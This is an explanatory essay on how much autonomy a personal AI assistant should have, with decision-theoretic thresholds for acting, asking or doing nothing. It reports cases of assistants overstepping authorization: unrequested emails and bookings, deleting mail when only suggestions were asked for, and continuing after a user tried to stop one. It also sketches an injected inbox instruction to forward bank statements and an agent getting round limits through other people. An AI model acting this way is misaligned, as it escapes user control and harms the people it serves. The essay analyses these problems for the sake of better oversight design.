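# When a Personal AI Assistant Should Act Without Asking: Defaults, Reports and Overrides

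## What it means to let an assistant act for you

A personal AI assistant is an AI model that acts through software tools on one person's accounts, files and money. When a chatbot that only answers questions makes a mistake, nothing happens until somebody relies on the answer, but an assistant may have already sent a message or charged a card by the time its user learns of the mistake. Anyone who uses such an assistant has to decide which actions it may take without asking, what it must report afterwards, and how to stop, reverse or forbid actions without checking every one.

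Suppose a user gives an assistant access to her email and calendar and tells it to keep both tidy. The inbox holds several hundred unread shop newsletters, an old thread with a former landlord about a deposit, and a few messages from people waiting for an answer. The calendar has two entries for lunch with the same friend, one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday, and a meeting on Thursday that overlaps with a dentist's appointment. The user probably didn't think about whether "tidy" includes deleting the landlord thread or only moving it out of sight, or whether the assistant may reply to the people who are waiting. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues expect that what users tell an assistant about their preferences will almost always be unclear or incomplete.

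### Being able and being allowed

A language model produces text. To archive a message, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation another program offers (here, "archive") and supplies details such as the message's identifier. The software around the model reads the request, carries it out through the email service and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request or tells the user that it has finished. Shavit and colleagues call the company that builds and runs this software the system deployer and the company that trains the model the model developer, though one company often does both. Because the request and its execution are separate steps, the deployer's software can first check the call against a rule, delay it or ask the user about it, without relying on the model's good judgement.

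What an assistant can do depends on its tools and on the access that the email service gives it. That access tends to be broad, so a connection that lets an assistant archive mail may also let it delete and send mail. Authorization is what the user has permitted the assistant to do, and it is usually much narrower. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, retells two press reports about an assistant called Instinct. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that it sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee.

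Both are cases of overreach, an action beyond the user's authorization, whether or not it does harm. Stanton's email counts even though she described it as innocuous. Two second-hand anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they show how close a permitted action can be to one that nobody permitted. For example, finding a table and booking it may be consecutive calls to the same restaurant service.

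Blocking a tool call does not always prevent the result. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent could get round a restriction by emailing someone else and persuading them to take the disallowed action. For example, an assistant that is not allowed to cancel meetings could write to the organiser of Thursday's meeting and suggest that he cancel it.

### Four responses

For any particular action the assistant can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

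The assistant should archive the newsletters without asking. Archiving takes a message out of the inbox but leaves it searchable, and it is clearly what "tidy" means. The assistant should ask before deleting the landlord thread. It may have good reason to think the thread is no longer needed, but the user never said it could destroy anything. So it shows her an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one action before it happens.

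With the two lunches, the assistant almost certainly has permission to remove the stale duplicate, because that is part of its job. But it doesn't know which entry is stale. The user would need to answer its question with a day, such as "Wednesday", because "yes" wouldn't tell it which entry to remove.

Both kinds of question interrupt the user, but they need different remedies. She can avoid many permission questions by setting a standing rule, which covers a whole kind of action in advance, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending". The assistant can't learn the time of lunch from a standing rule, but it might find it in the friend's last message, and then it need not ask. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers train or prompt agents to seek clarification, especially where the answer may change what the agent does. They add that asking too often makes an assistant tiresome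 to use and can intrude on privacy.

An assistant should refuse some actions even though it could take them. Suppose one of the unread messages is from a stranger and tells any AI system reading it to forward the last three bank statements to a given address. The user did not write that instruction, and it does not have her authority just because it is in her inbox. The assistant should not forward the statements, and it should tell her about the attempt. It can also refuse the user's own instructions if she asks for help harming somebody. If one of her standing rules prevents it from carrying out a later request, it is better to tell her than to let her think the job is done.

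When the user has given no specific instruction, the assistant uses a delegation default for that kind of action: act, ask or never. Shavit and colleagues suggest a few common-sense defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not have their money spent and preferring the least disruptive action that achieves the goal. By that standard, an assistant should archive rather than delete. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had already proposed a more exact method in 1999, for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing their expected value to the user.

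### Before, during and after

A user can exercise control before, during or after an action. An override is any step she takes to stop, reverse, correct or forbid an action.

The user controls actions in advance through standing rules and approval prompts. A rule works without her attention, but she has to foresee the kind of action it covers. With a prompt, she doesn't have to foresee the action, but she has to understand what she is approving, which Shavit and colleagues treat as the main difficulty with approval. For example, the prompt "Delete 412 messages?" doesn't show that the landlord's receipt for the deposit is among them.

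Once an assistant is acting, control means being able to stop it. Shavit and colleagues want users to be able to shut an agent down completely or halt only one category of actions, for instance by withdrawing its access to financial credentials. An agent stopped halfway can leave problems behind. In their example, a user switches off an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people after it has sent two invitations. They propose that agents prepare a fallback before they begin, such as a script that would tell the two invitees that the meeting may not take place. Stopping can also fail, as it did in 2026 when an assistant went on deleting a user's email while she tried to halt it. Even disconnecting an account may not be enough. According to press reports that Vogel cites, one tester of Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected it.

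After the assistant acts, the user's control depends on having a record of what it did and a way to reverse it. The record can be a completion report, which the assistant writes, or an action log, which the software keeps without the model's input. Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger of actions as a lighter measure than approval, one that lets the user see far more of what the agent does without slowing it down. They add the condition that actions the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need her approval. This condition settles much of the inbox case. The assistant can archive messages and report it afterwards, but it needs the user's approval before it permanently deletes messages or sends mail, because neither can be reliably reversed.

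Reversing an action also requires somebody to notice it in time. Vogel cites a public record of incidents, kept by the security firm Manifold, with 59 entries since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and a security control detected only 11 of the 59. Publicly recorded incidents are probably not typical of misfiled email, so the 70-day figure does not apply directly. Still, many mail services empty their trash after about a month, so a user who first misses the landlord thread in the third month cannot restore it.

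### How much asking is too much

An assistant that asks about everything leaves the user with the work it was meant to take over. If it handles 200 items a day and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, the user spends 33 minutes a day on approvals and might as well sort the mail herself. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) recalls clearing his inbox every day by "snoozing" messages so that they would come back later, and suspects that he spent more time managing email than answering it. An assistant that constantly prompted him would have kept him at the same chore. Constant prompts also lead to worse decisions, since a person with many approvals to give must give each one quickly, and Shavit and colleagues warn that approval can become a rubber stamp.

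An assistant that never asks has the opposite fault. Suppose that 99 of every 100 actions are what the user wanted. At 200 actions a day, that still means two mistakes on an average day, and if the mistakes are independent, only about 13% of days will have none (0.99^200 ≈ 0.134). Most will be minor, such as a newsletter filed in the wrong folder, but the same error rate applied to payments or outgoing mail will sooner or later produce a mistake the user cannot undo. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent for Japanese cheesecake supplies. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

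Any workable arrangement therefore asks about some actions and not others, and much depends on how well it picks them.

### Earlier thinking about machines that act

Engineers faced this problem long before email. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles that a person steers from a distance while a computer does part of the work. Their scale of automation has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

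Software designers today would recognise the middle levels of the scale. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is an approval prompt. At level six, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. This is a hold window, a delay between the decision to act and the action taking effect, during which the user can cancel.

Above that, the levels differ only in what the human is told. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the computer at level seven acts and "then necessarily informs the human". At level eight it informs the human "only if asked", and at level nine "only if it, the computer, decides to". The action can be identical at all three. For example, an assistant might archive the newsletters and then list them, list them only on request, or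 mention them only when it finds a reason to. The inbox ends up the same, but the user's chance of catching an error shrinks with each level. Siegler expects a new excuse to spread among people with assistants, "my AI agent didn't flag this for me", which fits an assistant at level nine.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, although *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that it was never meant to. The scale also has no level for a machine that needs a piece of information, or for one that declines to act. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the assumption that a whole system operates at one level. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let the level vary between these stages. An assistant could then read and sort all the mail on its own, but only propose what to delete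 and wait for the user's approval. They also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A user whose assistant sorts her mail now has to supervise it, which takes a different kind of attention.

A single scale also makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020) objects to this and puts the two on separate axes, arguing that designers should aim high on both. This works fairly well for an inbox. An assistant can archive every newsletter without asking while its user keeps a list of protected senders, a log and a working undo button. The user no longer decides what happens to each message but can still change any of the assistant's decisions. The argument is weaker for sent email, because the user can't take a message back once it has gone out.

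*Delegating to Software Agents* (Milewski and Lewis, 1997) treats the user of a software agent as someone who delegates, much as a manager does, and draws on management research about handing work to other people. By 2023, language models had made such agents plausible for general use, and Shavit and colleagues published an early list of seven practices for them. Besides approval, defaults, a visible record and the ability to interrupt, the list covers testing whether an agent suits its task, automatic monitoring by a second AI system, and ways to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. Much of the paper consists of open questions, including which actions should always need approval. Its examples were mostly hypothetical because GPT-4, the model of the time, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

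### Assistants as consumer products

By late 2026, companies were offering assistants that act for their users. In September Meta revealed Muse, an agent that shops, sends emails and plans trips. Bell (2026), in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, writes that it works autonomously if the user trusts it to. Six weeks after its launch it still topped the App Store, according to Siegler (2026) in *Profoundly Proactive*, who adds that most people have no idea what to do with such assistants. Anthropic followed in October with Claude Duet, which CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*, described as a research preview for paying subscribers, with a waitlist. Mithun MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, also lists Google's Gemini Spark, OpenAI's Dots, Grok Bot, OpenClaw and Hermes. Scripps News (2026), in *AI agents are only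 as good as the personal information you share*, reports everyday uses such as organising an overfull inbox.

Sheridan and Verplank wrote for trained operators who watched one vehicle at a time. The person who now sets the rules for an assistant has had no training, is usually busy with something else, and may have connected her bank along with her calendar. Even if she authorizes the assistant to move money, the bank can still refuse it access. Vogel recounts that in October, large financial institutions reported personal agents operating inside customers' online accounts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let unvetted outside agents in, and the White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly.

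## Calculating when to act, ask or do nothing

Whether an assistant should act, ask or do nothing depends on how likely the user is to want the action and how bad a mistake would be for them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) combines the two in a decision rule and illustrates it with LookOut, a calendar assistant that Microsoft researchers built for the Outlook email program.

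### LookOut and its four outcomes

When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it. It used a text classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from examples, trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. At a lower probability it asked whether she wanted help, and at a still lower one it did nothing. If it could not identify a particular day, it showed her the likely week.

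Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. There are four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or doesn't. In his notation, A stands for acting, G for the user having the goal that the action serves, and ¬ for "not". Applied to an assistant that archives newsletters, the outcomes are these:

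| | The user wants the message archived (G) | The user does not want it archived (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant archives it (A) | u(A,G): the inbox is tidier | u(A,¬G): a message she needs is out of sight |
| The assistant does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G): the newsletter is still in the way | u(¬A,¬G): the message is where she expects it |

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of acting is the average of the two outcomes in the first row, weighted by their probabilities:

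p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

The expected utility of doing nothing is the same average for the second row:

p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Acting is better when p is high and doing nothing is better when p is low. To find the point where the two are equally good, set the expressions equal and solve for p:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

L is what the user loses if the assistant takes an action she didn't want, compared with doing nothing, and B is what she gains from an action she did want. The assistant should act when p, the probability that she wants the action, is above L / (L + B), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. It is 0.5 when the loss equals the benefit and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the benefit.

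The threshold depends on the circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window bothers her more. It falls when she has a large screen, because the window covers less of her work, and when she is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help is worse for her. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them with their own or set the thresholds directly.

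LookOut's mistakes did little harm, because the user could close the window or correct the draft. An assistant that sends mail or deletes files can use the same formula, but L may be far larger and much harder to estimate.

### A worked example in minutes

Suppose that a right action saves the user B = 5 minutes and a wrong one loses her L = 10 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the losses below unless a study is named. Lost money or embarrassment can be counted as the number of minutes she would give up to avoid it.

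The threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. At p = 0.8, acting gains 5 minutes four times out of five and loses 10 minutes one time in five, an average gain of 2 minutes per action. If a wrong action instead loses 200 minutes, perhaps because the user has to rewrite a deleted document, the threshold rises to 200/205, or about 0.976. At p = 0.8, the assistant should then leave the document alone.

The example scores doing nothing as zero, which is not always right. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests when language models should answer a question and when they should decline. It penalizes a model for declining a question it could have answered, since the user then has to look for help elsewhere. A correct answer scores 1. If a wrong answer scores −10 and declining scores 0, a model should answer when its probability of being correct is above 10/11, or 0.91. If a needless refusal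 scores −2, the threshold falls to 8/11, or 0.73.

Doing nothing can also be worth more than zero, because the assistant may learn something by waiting. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that extends Horvitz's rule to assistants built on language models, includes this benefit in the value of staying silent. For example, an assistant that doesn't know which of two lunch entries is out of date may find out from the friend's next message. Waiting until Monday evening does no harm if the earlier lunch is on Tuesday.

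### Adding the question

Horvitz then adds asking as a third option. Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the action and worse when they do. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Doctors already had a rule of this form, with testing in place of asking. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) advises withholding treatment when a disease is improbable, treating without further tests when it is probable enough, and testing only in between.

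Suppose each question takes c = 0.5 minutes of the user's time and she always answers correctly. The assistant then acts only when the action is right, so asking is worth pB − c. This is better than doing nothing when p is above c/B, or 0.1. Acting without asking is worth pB − (1 − p)L. This is better than asking when the expected loss (1 − p)L is smaller than c, which means p must be above 1 − c/L, or 0.95. An assistant that is 80% sure does best by asking, though acting without asking would still be better than doing nothing.

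With L = 200, the assistant should ask unless p is above 0.9975, which allows one error in 400 actions. This upper threshold is the same however large the benefit B is, because the user gets B from a right action whether or not the assistant asks first.

This calculation applies to an approval prompt, where nothing happens if the user says no. Asking for a missing fact is worth more, because the user gets the benefit even when the assistant's first guess was wrong. For example, if she tells it which lunch entry is stale, it can remove the right one. Asking is then worth B − c, so acting on a guess is better only if the probability that the guess is right is above 1 − c/(B + L), or about 0.967 with L = 10.

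*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to questions with several possible answers. The agent considers each answer the user might give, estimates how good its best action would be afterwards, and averages over the answers. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of the question. In tests that included flight choices, online shopping and medical diagnosis, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds in 18 of 20 conditions. One reason is that a single threshold requires the same confidence for a guess about an animal as for a guess about a disease. However, the experimenters specified how good or bad each outcome would be, so the tests don't show how well the method works when the agent has to estimate this itself.

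The time a question takes from the user is uncertain too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve all 18 actions spent 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per prompt. They had nothing else to do, so this figure leaves out the time people lose when a question interrupts other work. The half minute in the example allows 22 seconds for that.

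Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, split the cost of asking into notifying the user, taking up her time for an answer, and delaying the task until she replies. An agent that has other work to do can ask early and carry on, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. They also prove that when several agents share one user, no rule that considers each task separately is optimal, because answering one agent delays her answers to the others. In 864 simulated cases, a method that took account of how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The simulations assumed that the agents knew all the costs and probabilities, but the basic point also holds for a single assistant with two questions, because asking the second is worse if it keeps the user from answering an urgent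 first one.

### When the user doesn't read the question

Now suppose that the user approves every right action but catches only a share q of the wrong ones. The other wrong actions go ahead with her approval, so asking is worth pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c. It beats acting without asking only if

q(1 − p)L > c

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. Asking also becomes riskier compared with doing nothing, since she may approve a mistake. Asking is better than doing nothing only when p is above [(1 − q)L + c] / [B + (1 − q)L].

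Two studies give an idea of q. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. This may understate their attention, because some of them probably welcomed a few of the extra actions. The other figure is much lower and comes from coding: according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. With B = 5 and c = 0.5, asking is the best option in the following ranges:

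| Share of wrong actions the user catches (q) | Asking is best if L = 10 | Asking is best if L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p between 0.10 and 0.95 | p between 0.10 and 0.9975 |
| 0.596 | p between 0.50 and 0.92 | p between 0.948 and 0.996 |
| 0.136 | never | p between 0.975 and 0.982 |

In each case the assistant should do nothing below the range where asking is best, and act above it. Where asking is never best, it should switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.67. An assistant that is 90% sure about a 200-minute risk should ask an attentive user, but do nothing if the user is likely to approve the action without checking it.

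Asking can be the best option for some p only if q exceeds c/B + c/L. With L = 10, this minimum is 0.15, slightly more than the share of wrong actions the coding testers caught. As L grows, the minimum falls towards c/B, which is 0.1. If a user catches fewer than one in ten wrong actions, asking is therefore never the best option, however large the possible loss.

The "never" in the table depends on the assumption that a question takes half a minute. If it takes only 8 seconds, asking is best when the probability that the action is right is between about 0.64 and 0.90, even with q = 0.136 and L = 10. On the other hand, the formula ignores right actions that the user refuses. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions their task required. At that rate, with B = 5, a question about an action that is almost certainly right would lose the user roughly 0.3 more minutes on average.

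### When a report can replace a question

The assistant can also act first and tell the user afterwards. Suppose she has probability d of noticing an error in time to undo it, and undoing it recovers a share r of the loss. The average loss from a wrong action then falls from L to L(1 − dr). In Horvitz's terms, reporting and undoing raise u(A,¬G), the utility of an unwanted action, which lowers the threshold for acting.

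With L = 10, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the loss falls to 2.8 minutes. Acting now beats a perfectly answered question above p = 0.82, where it previously needed 0.95. But the user has to read the report, including the reports on actions that were right. If this takes m minutes per action, the report can replace the question when

(1 − p)L(1 − dr) + m < c

In words, the expected loss that undoing the action doesn't repair, plus the time spent reading, must be less than the loss from asking the question. With m = 0.1, the threshold is 0.86.

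Because d and r multiply, a report is of little use if either is near zero. An assistant can report a sent email promptly and clearly, but if the user can't retrieve it, r is close to zero and the report only adds to her reading. The threshold for acting is then 0.96, slightly higher than with no report. If the possible loss is large, a report may not reduce it enough. With L = 200 and d and r back at their earlier values, a mistake still loses the user 56 minutes on average, and the assistant needs p above 0.993 to act without asking.

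Reading a report has to take less time than answering a question. This is easy to achieve when one report covers many actions. If the user can check a list of 20 archived newsletters in a minute, m is only 0.05, whereas answering 20 separate prompts would take her 10 minutes.

If she answers questions carelessly and nobody corrects the mistakes she approves, a report is better than a question when (1 − p)L(q − dr) < c − m. If dr is at least as large as q, and m is less than c, the report is better at every value of p. With d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, dr is 0.72, which is higher than either study's figure for q.

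That result is too optimistic to rely on, because someone who skims prompts will probably skim reports too. If d is also 0.136, the loss falls only from 10 to about 8.8 minutes. When the time spent reading the report is included, the assistant would need p above 0.954 to skip a question that the user would answer perfectly, compared with 0.95 without a report. Designers therefore need to measure how often users notice errors in reports before replacing questions with reports.

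### Who should do the calculation

A developer might tell the language model how harmful a mistake would be and let it decide what to do. Experiments with question answering suggest that this works badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer and nothing for declining, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, although their stated confidence was often much lower. When a separate program applied the threshold to that stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on a very hard exam. Their scores remained below zero, the score for declining every question, as one would expect if the models were overconfident.

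*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of wording. In 12 versions of small open models, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. So a model that declines more often after a warning about risk may not have weighed the risk. Larger models may respond better to the threshold. Moon cites an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than if they had declined everything.

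Greater ability does not reliably help either. In tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall utility score was slightly lower.

None of these experiments involved email or payments, but they suggest that the model should supply the probability and the software around it should apply the threshold, as LookOut did. That probability has to be accurate. When Moon adjusted a model's confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the threshold to another set, this method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple instruction that offered "I abstain" as a reply. Similarly, confidence adjusted on newsletters may be inaccurate for invoices.

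### Guessed costs and rare disasters

An obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows the utilities. The user has probably never thought about how many minutes she loses to a misfiled message, and the assistant knows even less.

A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. An assistant that is 99% sure should act without asking for any loss below 50 minutes, so it doesn't matter whether the loss is 5 minutes or 40. The estimate needs to be more precise near the threshold. At p = 0.93 in the original example, the assistant should ask if L is 10 minutes and act if L is 5 minutes.

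Comparisons can also replace absolute guesses about harm. To rate how harmful errors would be on 15,000 questions, Lei and colleagues showed judges four questions at a time and had them pick the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned these choices into a continuous scale. A user could do the same with a handful of actions, since judging whether deleting a photo is worse than archiving a receipt is easier than putting a number on either. Comparisons alone don't convert harm into minutes, though, and the judges were language models, whose choices people checked on a selected sample.

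*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting a tolerable rate for one kind of error, acting alone when help would have improved the result, and having the agent seek help as rarely as possible within that limit. The designer then doesn't have to put a number on the burden of each question. Someone still has to choose the acceptable rate, and a single rate for everything would give misfiling a newsletter the same weight as deleting a contract.

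Rare disasters make L harder to estimate. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 wrong actions waste 10 minutes each and the remaining one wastes 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of full-time work. The average loss is 110 minutes, and the disaster accounts for 100 of them. A designer who studied 300 mistakes would have a 74% chance of seeing no disaster, and in that case would set L at 10. The assistant would then act without asking once p reached 0.95, when it should keep asking until p reaches 0.995.

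A firm limit protects the user sooner than more data would. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent turns to a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so even an agent with 99.9% confidence must turn to a person before making an irreversible payment. Anthropic goes further with some actions in its coding assistant. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to send them has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself.

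Tang and colleagues express a similar limit as a probability. Their agent may not take an action if the chance of a loss above some severe level exceeds a small maximum. This is more flexible than a list of forbidden actions, but it requires estimating the probability of rare events, which is the hardest kind to estimate. A cap that the software enforces, such as a payment card with $50 on it, doesn't require that estimate. The cap has to cover later charges as well. A check on the price of a reservation might not have stopped Jason Yeh's restaurant booking, because the cancellation fee came afterwards.

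### Repeated errors and harm to other people

The rule deals with one action at a time, while an assistant may take hundreds in a day, but the rule still works about as well if the errors are independent. Suppose the assistant has 200 actions to consider, with p = 0.96 and L = 10 minutes. If it acts on all of them, it makes about eight errors and the user loses about 80 minutes. Asking about all of them takes 100 minutes of her time, so acting is still slightly better. If she finds eight errors a day intolerable, then each error is worse for her than losing 10 minutes, and L should be higher.

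When errors could share a cause, the assistant should apply the calculation to the whole group of actions and ask about the pattern. Suppose it mistakes her accountant's messages for newsletters and is about to archive 60 of them. If it is 99% sure, the rule for single actions lets it archive each one without asking. But the expected loss for the group is 0.01 × 60 × 10, or 6 minutes, which is twelve times what she would lose by answering one question, "Are these newsletters?", that settles all 60 cases. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes a related point about institutions, which delegate authority by approving rules rather than each action. A cap on similar actions, say 20 deletions before the assistant must stop, also limits the damage when it fails to notice that the cases are connected.

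Another weakness is that Horvitz's utilities measure value to the user, while an assistant's mistakes can also affect others. If it wrongly moves a meeting of eight people and each loses 10 minutes, the user loses 10 minutes but the group loses 80. Counting everyone's loss raises the threshold for acting without asking from 0.95 to 0.994. The designer has to include these losses deliberately, since the other seven people don't set the assistant's preferences and may never see its reports.

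Even then, asking the user only partly solves the problem. She can accept harm to herself, but she can't consent on a friend's behalf to the assistant publishing the friend's medical news. A hard limit is better for such harm than a heavier penalty in the calculation, because a large enough benefit to the user could still outweigh the penalty for harming someone else.

### Permission as a limit

Some users object to an action they didn't authorize even when it turns out well. Katie Jacobs Stanton's complaint about Instinct, for example, concerned an innocuous email. Under the calculation so far, a harmless and useful email is a success even if the user didn't authorize it.

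Yan's study offers some indirect evidence. The simulated assistant proposed several extra actions that looked helpful. Of the 34 people who had to approve everything, 22 refused a $12 travel insurance policy, and 22 refused to let the assistant read their recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Thirty allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight, so they did not reject all initiative. The study recorded decisions made beforehand and never showed participants an unauthorized action that had gone well, so it doesn't show how many would have minded afterwards.

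Tang and colleagues treat permission as a constraint. Their agent keeps a record of what the user has verifiably allowed, removes every other external action from its options, and then compares the expected utilities of those that remain, including asking for permission and doing nothing. The agent can revise its estimate of what the user wants based on patterns in her behaviour, but it needs her verified consent to change the record. If a designer instead lowered the utility of every unauthorized action by a fixed amount, the assistant would still act without permission whenever the expected benefit was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

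In the insurance case, an assistant might be 99% sure that the user wants a $12 policy that she could cancel the next day. The threshold formula favours buying it at once because the possible loss is so small, but under the constraint the assistant has to ask. If the user gets tired of such questions, she can allow all travel purchases under $20, and the assistant can then use the calculation to decide which of them to make.

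## Whether high confidence amounts to permission

As the insurance example shows, confidence and permission rest on different evidence, so an assistant can't infer one from the other. The assistant's stated confidence is also often too high.

### Four separate questions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks her assistant to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The assistant gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing.

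Just before the first deletion, the assistant might have given these probabilities, which are illustrative:

| Question | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does Emily want this promotion gone? | 0.97 | She never opens mail from this shop |
| Will the deletion work? | 0.99 | The email service has carried out the same call many times |
| Will the result be good for her? | 0.96 | The message contains no receipt, ticket or deadline |
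| Has she permitted the deletion? | 0.03 | She asked for suggestions |

Horvitz's rule uses only the probability that she wants the deletion. If a mistake loses her 10 minutes and a question takes half a minute, the threshold for acting without asking is 0.95, so the assistant would delete the message. Another hundred unopened promotions would make the assistant more confident that she wants it deleted, but she would still have asked only for suggestions.

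The other answers can differ from each other too. Emily might want to delete a message she will need for her tax return, or the service might report a deletion it never carried out. But the difference between what a user would like and what she has allowed is the easiest to overlook, because it can matter even when nothing goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concludes that a permission system should distinguish the actions available to an agent from those the user has requested. A permission to spend money doesn't make that distinction, but Yan's questionnaire has one item about a small fee needed to finish a requested task and another about an optional extra the user never requested.

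### What calibration measures

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it states 95% confidence in each of 100 actions, about 95 of them should be right. If only 80 are, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a rule that lets it act above a confidence threshold no longer protects the user.

With the figures from Emily's case, the threshold is 0.95 and the assistant acts on all 100. If its stated confidence were accurate, it would make five mistakes and lose the user 50 minutes, the same time that 100 questions would take. It actually makes 20 mistakes, which lose her 200 minutes. Raising the threshold would not reliably fix this, because another assistant with the same record may state 99%.

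If the software keeps a record of past outcomes, it can correct the assistant's stated confidence. It would treat 95% as 80% and ask the user about all 100 actions, which would take her 50 minutes instead of the 200 she would otherwise lose. She would have to answer all 100 questions because the assistant gave every action the same figure, so the software couldn't tell which 20 were wrong.

Another assistant states 98% confidence for 70 actions, of which 69 are right, and 88% for 30 more, of which 11 are right. It also averages 95% confidence and is right 80 times out of 100. But it acts on the 70, making one mistake, and asks about the 30, so the user loses only 25 minutes.

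The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups actions by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success rate. It is 0.15 for the assistant that always states 95% and about 0.16 for the more useful one, so it does not show which is more useful. Researchers therefore also report a ranking score called AUROC, the probability that a right action received higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. The assistant that always states 95% scores 0.5, the same as chance, while the other scores about 0.91. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested one method that appeared well calibrated although its ranking was close to chance.

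*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterexample to show that well-calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose a trip needs ten bookings and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten are right on about 60% of trips. If the errors always occur together, the figure is 95%, and if no two ever occur on the same trip, it is 50%. In all three cases, the assistant could truthfully report 95% confidence in each booking. Lin and colleagues also found that errors at different steps were linked in records of real agent runs, so multiplying the step probabilities would not have been a safe way to estimate whether the whole task would succeed.

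### How accurate stated confidence is

Much of the evidence comes from programming, where tests can show whether the work succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the probability that it was correct. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the model succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

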